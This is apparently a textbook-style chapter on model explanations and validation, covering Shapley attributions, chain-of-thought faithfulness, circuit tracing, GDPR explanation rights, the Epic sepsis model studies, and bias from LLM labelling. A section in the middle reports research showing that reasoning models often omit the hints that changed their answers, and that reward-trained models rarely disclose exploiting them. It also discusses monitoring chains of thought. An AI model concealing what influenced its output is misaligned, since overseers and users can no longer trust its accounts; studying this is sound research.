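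The survey also suggests that banks often don't apply the same checks to AI systems as to other models. In 2026, 59% of respondents said their institutions list AI systems separately from other models, up from 14% a year earlier, and 42% said they never validate the systems on the separate list. The most common control on AI was human review, which 71% reported. The apartment experiments suggest a way to improve that review with little effort. A loan officer checking an AI-written credit memo could read the applicant's file and note her own view of the loan before opening the memo.

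## Explanations of a model's output and whether they are faithful

An AI-written credit memo usually gives reasons for its recommendation. Suppose a memo recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's income is irregular. The loan officer may well accept this, since lenders often refuse loans for that reason. But the LLM might still have recommended refusal if the applicant had a steady salary, and might have changed its recommendation if the applicant had a different postcode.

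An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people who know the subject, and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. In this example the memo is plausible but unfaithful. To discover this, the officer would have to change the income history to a steady salary, leave everything else alone and run the LLM again, because reading the memo more carefully would not reveal it. If the LLM still recommends refusal, the irregular income was not needed for the result.

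An explanation also differs from a *justification*, which gives reasons an output or decision was right. A memo that disclosed the reliance on the postcode would be a faithful explanation but a bad justification. If the officer finds three unpaid debts in the file, she has a justification for refusing the loan even if the debts did not affect the LLM's output. A safety committee investigating why a model failed needs a faithful explanation, while an applicant who thinks the refusal was unfair is also entitled to ask for a justification.

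### Dividing a prediction among the facts behind it

*Feature attribution* methods give each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to one output. These numbers are post hoc explanations, since a separate program calculates them after the model has made its prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly.

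Suppose a hospital's readmission model uses two facts about a patient. Fact A is that she had two admissions in the past year, and fact B is that she lives alone. The model predicts a 10% chance of return with neither fact, 30% with A only, 20% with B only, and 60% with both. A fact's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the prediction when the facts are added one at a time, in every possible order.

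- If A comes first, it raises the prediction from 10 to 30, which is 20 points. If it comes second, it raises the prediction from 20 to 60, which is 40 points. The average is 30.
- If B comes first, it adds 10 points, and if it comes second, it adds 30. The average is 20.

The two values add up to 50, which is exactly the gap between 10 and 60. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

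The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain *i*, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software often estimates the values from a sample of those sets.

If the patient did not live alone, the prediction would fall by 30 points, from 60 to 30, although B's value of 20 could easily be read as meaning a fall of 20. Without the admissions it would fall by 40, not 30. On their own, A adds 20 points and B adds 10, and the other 20 appear only when a patient has both. The Shapley method splits those 20 points equally between A and B, but somebody who sees only the final values cannot tell that it did so.

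### The choice of baseline

A model normally needs a value for every feature, so it cannot make a prediction from no features. The software fills in the missing values from a *baseline*, which can be one reference case or a sample of cases. The calculation above assumed a baseline patient who had no admissions and lives with her family. An analyst could just as well choose one who had no admissions and lives alone, or a group in which half the patients live alone.

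| Baseline (no admissions in each) | Neither fact | A only | B only | Both | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with family | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Lives alone | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Half live alone | 15 | 45 | 20 | 60 | 35 | 10 |

The model, the patient and the prediction of 60% are the same in every row, yet the value for living alone ranges from 0 to 20. It is 0 when the patient is compared with somebody who also lives alone, because living alone then cannot explain any of the difference. All three values are correct for their own comparisons. The statement "living alone contributed 20 points" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear who the patient was compared with. Analysts who accept the software's default baseline may not know who that was.

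### Why attributions fail to predict what a change would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and similar attribution methods can be no better than guessing at answering "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would have got an applicant the loan. Many people use attributions to answer such questions.

Suppose two models predict readmission from length of stay alone. Both give 40% to a patient who stayed five days, and both have an average prediction of 20% across the baseline patients, so SHAP attributes 20 percentage points to length of stay in each case. But the predicted risk rises with every extra day in one model, while in the other it peaks at day three and is falling by day five. An analyst can't learn from the SHAP value whether a sixth day would raise the prediction, because the value is the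 same for both models even though a sixth day would raise the prediction in the first and lower it in the second.

The theorem covers any method that is *complete*, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets credit for its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. Suppose a user tries to tell from such attributions whether a model has some local behaviour, such as output that rises with income. Sensitivity is the chance that she detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance that she rules it out when it is not. For a flexible enough class of models, including most neural networks, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which she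 could achieve by tossing a coin.

This may be a worst case that depends on contrived models no training process would produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and checked whether attributions revealed what happened when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Some simpler methods, which look only at how the model behaves near the case in question, did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. The result does not apply to linear models, for which all these methods give the right answer, so it gives statisticians little reason to worry about using SHAP on the log-odds of a simple logistic regression.

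Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose investigators took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison, although a value of zero does not imply this.

Their alternative is to decide on the exact question and run the model repeatedly with the relevant feature changed. This takes little computation for a hospital model with a dozen inputs, but it can take a lot for images. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model reacts to a small change in any of ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes giving credit to groups of features, and proves that standard attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated. A hospital might report one figure for "previous use of hospital services" rather than dividing it arbitrarily among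 admissions, emergency visits and outpatient appointments.

### Disagreement between methods, and analysts who misread them

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. An analyst who runs several methods and reports the most sensible-looking result is selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

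Data scientists also misread the output of a single method. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and people can inspect these curves directly. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate missing values that had been filled in badly. This made the predictions jump at age 38.

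Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age, and the group found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". The explanation was faithful, since the model did favour people aged 38, but the participant wrongly treated an accurate description of the model as evidence that the model was right.

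The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicion about it or to rate it as not ready for use. Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately say what the score on a chart for an individual prediction meant. Those who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and people with more machine learning experience were more cautious about deploying the model.

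These user studies are several years old, and the tools and training may have improved since then, but the Shapley value is still calculated the same way. An employer can repeat the most useful part of the survey in five minutes by asking an analyst to explain what the number on the axis means.

### The model's own account

LLMs can explain their outputs in words, which makes the explanations easier to read than a chart and harder to doubt. Many current models are *reasoning models*, trained to generate a long working-out, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. If the chain of thought were faithful, a practitioner could read it to learn why the model produced a particular output.

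In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the length of a chain of thought is not evidence that it is faithful. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

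Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them more recent. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Another LLM judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

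The acknowledgement rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% when presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36% when presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The two lower rates matter for analysts because their prompts often include similar information, such as a senior colleague's opinion or the findings of the last analysis.

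DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first test and 75% in the second, but this does not show that models became more faithful. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The definition makes a large difference because a chain of thought can mention a professor's opinion without revealing that the answer depended on it. When Young graded the same cases by searching for keywords and passing the unclear ones to a panel of three LLMs, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 54% to 97%.

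Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question without a hint only once, and an LLM's answer can change between identical runs even at temperature 0. Counting those switches would make the models look less faithful than they are, because there was no influence to acknowledge. Young also tested no closed models, so a practitioner who uses one should not assume that any of his rates apply to it.

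Young's rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, which may also explain the gap. Either way, an analyst who keeps only the final answer discards most of the evidence.

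*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is river X longer than river Y?" and "Is river Y longer than river X?" Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

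All of these tests compare outputs with other outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure consistency rather than the model's inner workings. Passing therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a chain of thought that mentions the professor may still misdescribe everything else. Failing is still evidence against the explanation, because if a hint changed the answer and the text leaves it out, the text has omitted something that mattered.

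Other researchers, including Baker and colleagues, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is not perfectly faithful. This seems right, because an analyst who reads in the chain of thought that the user hopes the effect is real has found something worth following up. She learns much less from a chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious.

### Explanations requested after the answer

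An explanation requested after the answer cannot have affected it, unlike a chain of thought, which can affect the answer because its text becomes part of the model's input. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and examined how it reached 95. One group of internal components estimated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. People usually write this when they explain a sum, so it is a likely continuation of the text.

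Other LLMs also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models add by rotating this helix, much as you can add five hours to nine o'clock by moving the hour hand around a clock face.

A practitioner can test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. For example, the actuary whose LLM labels injury claims from case notes could ask it to quote the phrase that decided each of 200 labels, delete that phrase from each note, and run the notes again. If 120 labels change, and few change when she reruns the original notes, she has decent evidence that those phrases mattered. In the other 80 cases, the phrase was not necessary for the label but may still have contributed to it. A note that mentions both a torn ligament and a surgeon's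 referral might contain two sufficient reasons, which she could check by deleting both.

### Tracing one output inside the model

To find out how a model added two numbers, researchers had to examine the values computed inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a range of outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The individual units of an LLM are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, they could then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which components influenced which others in producing the output. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

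When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph suggested that it had worked from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut, rather than simply recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the components for Texas and activating those for California, and the output changed to Sacramento.

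This is much better evidence about a single output than the model's own account, because it does not depend on what the model writes about itself. If Texas had played no part in the calculation, replacing it with California should not have produced the capital of California. Run transparency, Creel's term for knowing what happened on one particular occasion, is partly achievable for an LLM.

This method is far from ready for routine use, however. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model does not reproduce the original exactly, so a graph is a hypothesis until someone confirms it by intervening in the original. Their introductory examples are also very short, such as one sentence or a rhyming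 couplet, whereas a case note can run to several pages.

The actuary could not do this work on a closed model, because she does not have its parameters. She could ask the supplier whether it has investigated how the model handles medical text, but she should not expect a graph for claim number 31,406. If the supplier offers one, she might ask what happened to the output when its engineers intervened on the components in the graph.

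### What an affected person can demand: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

An attribution graph is of little use to someone harmed by an automated decision. The most important recent ruling on what that person can demand is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. An Austrian court disagreed in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision considered that the company had done enough, and CK went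 to court again.

The company gave CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract had found the opposite. The company had apparently explained a different output from the one behind the refusal.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means, in effect, that the explanation must be faithful. If the national court confirms that there were two different results, the company must explain the difference. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so that she can understand which of her data the company used and can contest the decision. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex.

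Handing over the formula therefore does not satisfy the duty. A formula can be a perfectly faithful explanation, but most people could not use it to find out what went wrong in their own case. The Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason. A friendly letter with invented reasons would also fail, because people could understand it but it would be false.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that Shapley values are poorly suited to this, but rerunning the model with the changed data gives the answer directly. The hospital could explain its missed call in the same way, even if European law did not apply to it: "Your record did not show that you live alone. If it had, your estimated risk would have been 45% instead of 20%, and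 we ring everyone above 40%." The patient's family can understand this and see that the record was wrong.

A company can abuse this approach by choosing which changes to report. Hearing that she would have passed if she were twenty years older would not help CK much. A fair explanation would include the changes that made the largest difference and any that she could check or correct.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot decide for themselves what to withhold. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The national court still has to decide CK's dispute (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

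The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. That largely stops a firm that only sells scores from arguing that its customer makes the decision. The legal duty falls on the organisation, but a data scientist will usually have to work out what the model did before anyone can explain it in plain language.

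### What each explanation can support

In an audit or a report to a safety committee, it helps to state exactly which claim an explanation supports.

| Explanation | Can be cited as evidence of | Cannot be cited as evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How one prediction differs from a stated baseline, by a stated method | What would happen if a feature changed |
| Rerunning the model with changed inputs | What would have changed this output, in this version of the model | What would happen to the person if their circumstances changed |
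| Chain of thought | Influences that deserve a test | The absence of other influences |
| Reasons requested after the answer | What a plausible reason would look like | How the model produced the answer |
| Attribution graph with interventions | Some of the steps behind the output studied | The model's behaviour on other inputs |

None of the five is evidence that an output was correct. The data scientists who saw the jump at age 38 had a faithful explanation of a bad model. To find out how often the model was wrong, they would have needed to compare its predictions with people's real incomes.

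## Checking scores and labels against known outcomes

Statisticians call this comparison *validation*. It tests whether a model's outputs are accurate enough for a stated use, on data not used to build the model. The practitioner has to state the use because a model accurate enough to decide whom to phone first may not be accurate enough to decide who gets a bed.

The easiest data to get are *held-out data*. The statistician sets aside 4,000 of her 20,000 admissions, trains the model on the other 16,000, and uses it to score the 4,000. This exposes overfitting, because chance patterns in the larger set will mostly be absent from the smaller one. It does not expose problems that both sets share, such as the missing returns to other hospitals, so the model can look more accurate than it is. She can also easily spoil the check by trying twenty models on the 4,000 admissions and reporting the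 best result, because that result is partly due to chance.

*External validation* uses data from another place or a later period. It is a harder test, and a more useful one for a hospital buying a model, as long as the patients in the data resemble its own.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks people. The usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

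*Calibration* is how well the scores match real frequencies. Of 1,000 patients with a score of 20%, about 200 should come back. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a supplier's update halved every probability, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same. But a hospital that phones everyone above 5% would stop phoning patients whose real risk is 8%, because the model would now give them 4%. A good AUC is enough if the ward phones the ten patients with the highest scores each day, but a fixed threshold also requires good calibration.

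### Why an alert is wrong more often where a condition is rare

Suppliers often describe an alert by its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. A nurse who receives an alert needs a different figure, the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are right. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition,

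PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Take an alert with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and two hospitals with 10,000 patients each.

| | 5% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 400 | 80 |
| False alerts (15% of everyone else) | 1,425 | 1,485 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 22% | 5% |

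The model is the same in both hospitals, but a nurse should expect more than one in five alerts to be real in the first and only one in twenty in the second. A practitioner who recommends the alert to the second hospital based on the first hospital's results has made a mistake that she could have avoided with a simple calculation using one local figure.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the condition becomes rarer. But they often change, because hospitals with different rates of a disease also have different kinds of patients.

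### The 2021 test of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

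The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It also generated alerts for 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Probably the most important result is that the alerts might have helped only 183 patients, those with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

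Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how the target was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh added that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong. Both AUCs may be correct, but a hospital that wants to find the cases its doctors are missing needs the Michigan one.

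Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. But a higher threshold would also make the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold cannot improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

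A later study at the same hospital found a more serious problem, which researchers call *label leakage*. If a model uses antibiotic orders as an input, its score can rise because a doctor has already begun treatment, which makes the alert correct but useless. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem on 77,582 hospital stays by varying which scores it included.

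| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop in performance may have happened because hospitals have less data on a patient early in a stay, but that is when doctors need the warning.

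### What hospitals could have known

Hospitals could have learned this before 2021. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One of its authors worked for Epic. The study found an AUC of 0.73, which was below Epic's range even though the study also identified sepsis from billing codes. The model typically reached the study's threshold seven hours after doctors had ordered the first lactate test, a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis. Readers could have suspected from this delay that the model was reacting to what doctors had already done.

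The study was not all bad news for Epic. The model did better than the warning score the hospitals were using, and 44% of its alerts were right. But sepsis had occurred in 18% of the Colorado stays. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a hospital where it occurs in 7% should expect only about 21% of alerts to be right. A statistician at Michigan could have worked that out before the model went live. She could not have predicted the full drop to 12%, which happened because the model also caught a smaller share of cases there. (The two studies used slightly different thresholds and different definitions of sepsis, so the comparison is rough.)

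A hospital could also have asked Epic how it had defined sepsis and when it had counted sepsis as starting. Or it could have run the model for a few months, storing the scores without showing them to anyone, and compared them with its own patients' outcomes. Neither check requires the model's parameters. It did help to know that medication was among the inputs, which Bennett and colleagues had published, so some understanding of the model complemented testing.

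### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It adds together the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Most of its alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

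That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The model had passed its test in both places, but if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected to. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a 2023 article, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and their own results support the claim in its title. They also report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

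Doctors in the study could see the new model's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, so the model may have looked more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models, which is somewhat reassuring.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts. They checked the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Even a "known" outcome therefore depends partly on the chosen definition, and practitioners should be able to explain their choice.

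Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At a threshold of 9, which balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases under the consensus definition and 19% of other patients. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, so only 11% of the flagged patients had it.

None of these figures measure whether the alerts help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose clinicians saw Epic's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. This is the hospital's own account of a study at one site, but the study tested whether showing the alerts helped, which an AUC cannot measure. A mediocre model may still be useful where giving a patient a second look takes little time.

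### Small groups and changing conditions

An overall figure can hide large differences between groups of patients. In the Massachusetts study, the AUC under the consensus definition was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they were easy to rank low. Among patients admitted to hospital from the department, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards should pay more attention to the AUC for admitted patients.

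Results for groups with few cases can be meaningless even when they look precise. For obstetric admissions, Dutta and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.04 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05) under one definition and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) under another. Both figures depend on a single woman with sepsis among 1,397 patients. The researchers calculated the intervals by redrawing patients at random from the data, and this method cannot show how a second woman with sepsis would have scored. An analyst who reports group results should always print the number of cases beside them.

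A model that passed its tests can also get worse later. Statisticians call this *drift*, and it can happen because of changes in the patients, the disease or the way staff record things. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was flagging 9% of patients a day three weeks before each health system's first case and 21% three weeks after. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

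Part of the rise came from having fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and had 35% fewer patients, so an unchanged number of alerts would have given a rate of about 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. Even so, hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, which requires different treatment from COVID-19.

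The share of patients flagged is useful to monitor because it is available the same day, whereas outcomes can take weeks to arrive. It cannot show that a model has become less accurate, but a sudden jump is a good reason to check, and somebody on duty should have the authority to switch the alerts off during the check.

### LLM labels used as data

An analyst who has an LLM label ten thousand customer comments usually wants a total or a difference between groups, and these results can be wrong even when most of the labels are right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even an LLM with 95% accuracy can bias an analysis by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

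Suppose a shop has 5,000 comments from customers in the north and 5,000 from customers in the south, and 20% of each group complain about delivery. The LLM labels every northern comment correctly. In the south, people use a local phrase that the LLM mistakes for a complaint, so it wrongly labels another 10% of southern comments as complaints. Its accuracy over all 10,000 comments is 95%. The analyst finds complaint rates of 20% in the north and 30% in the south, a difference that is highly statistically significant with samples this large. The LLM's errors account for the whole difference, so labeling more comments the same way would make the analyst more confident in a false result.

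In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 LLMs do each task with several reasonable prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

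The LLM labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Random labels did so 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses for which the human labels showed a difference and those for which they did not. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

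Accurate labelling did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a standard measure of labelling accuracy, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain. The risk was also no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed with one another.

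The 31% includes any conclusion that was significant with one set of labels and not with the other, so a shift from *p* = 0.04 to *p* = 0.06 was enough to count as an error. Error rates were highest near 0.05, where false positives approached 70%, but they remained substantial further away. The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But moving from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion one reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by only five percentage points, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

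Baumann and colleagues also found that a dishonest analyst could usually get a false positive by selecting among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for about 70%. An honest analyst who tries several prompts and keeps the one whose results look sensible runs the same risk to a lesser degree, and so does one who lets an AI agent choose the prompt.

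The choice of LLM can also change the estimated size of an effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight LLMs to score the essays from a published experiment on teaching students to write scientific arguments. The estimated benefit of the teaching ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, depending only on which model scored the essays.

### Correcting the total with a hand-labelled sample

An analyst can repair much of this damage by having people label a random sample of the texts. The sample shows how often the LLM is wrong and in which direction, and the analyst uses the average error to correct the LLM's total. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods of this kind, both introduced in 2023: *prediction-powered inference*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and *design-based supervised learning*, by Egami and colleagues.

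Suppose an LLM labels 30% of 10,000 comments as complaints. It also labels a separate random sample of 500 comments from the same source, and people then read those 500. They find that the LLM wrongly labelled 40 of them (8%) as complaints and missed a complaint in another 10 (2%). On balance it overstated the share of complaints by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

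The uncertainty comes from both sets of comments. Score each error as +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and therefore

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000 + 0.0964 / 500) = 0.0146

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 27%. If the analyst had assumed the LLM's labels were all correct, she would have reported 29% to 31%, a much narrower interval that excludes the corrected estimate. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 500 hand-labelled comments, so having the LLM label another million would barely reduce it.

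She could also have used the 500 hand labels alone. If they contain 24% complaints, the interval is about 20% to 28%. The 10,000 LLM labels therefore improved her estimate about as much as 350 more hand labels would have. That may be well worth having, but it is far less than one might expect from 10,000 labels.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions. The analyst hand-labels a random 500 of the 10,000 comments, so each has a 5% chance of selection. For a comment that nobody checked, she keeps the LLM's label. For one that somebody did, she uses

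LLM label + (hand label − LLM label) / 0.05

If the LLM labelled the comment 1 and the person labelled it 0, the result is 1 − 20 = −19. That makes no sense as a label for one comment, but it counts the error 20 times, for itself and for the roughly 19 similar errors that nobody found. She then runs the regression on these values. In the shop example, the false difference between north and south would disappear on average, because the hand-labelled sample would include the southern errors.

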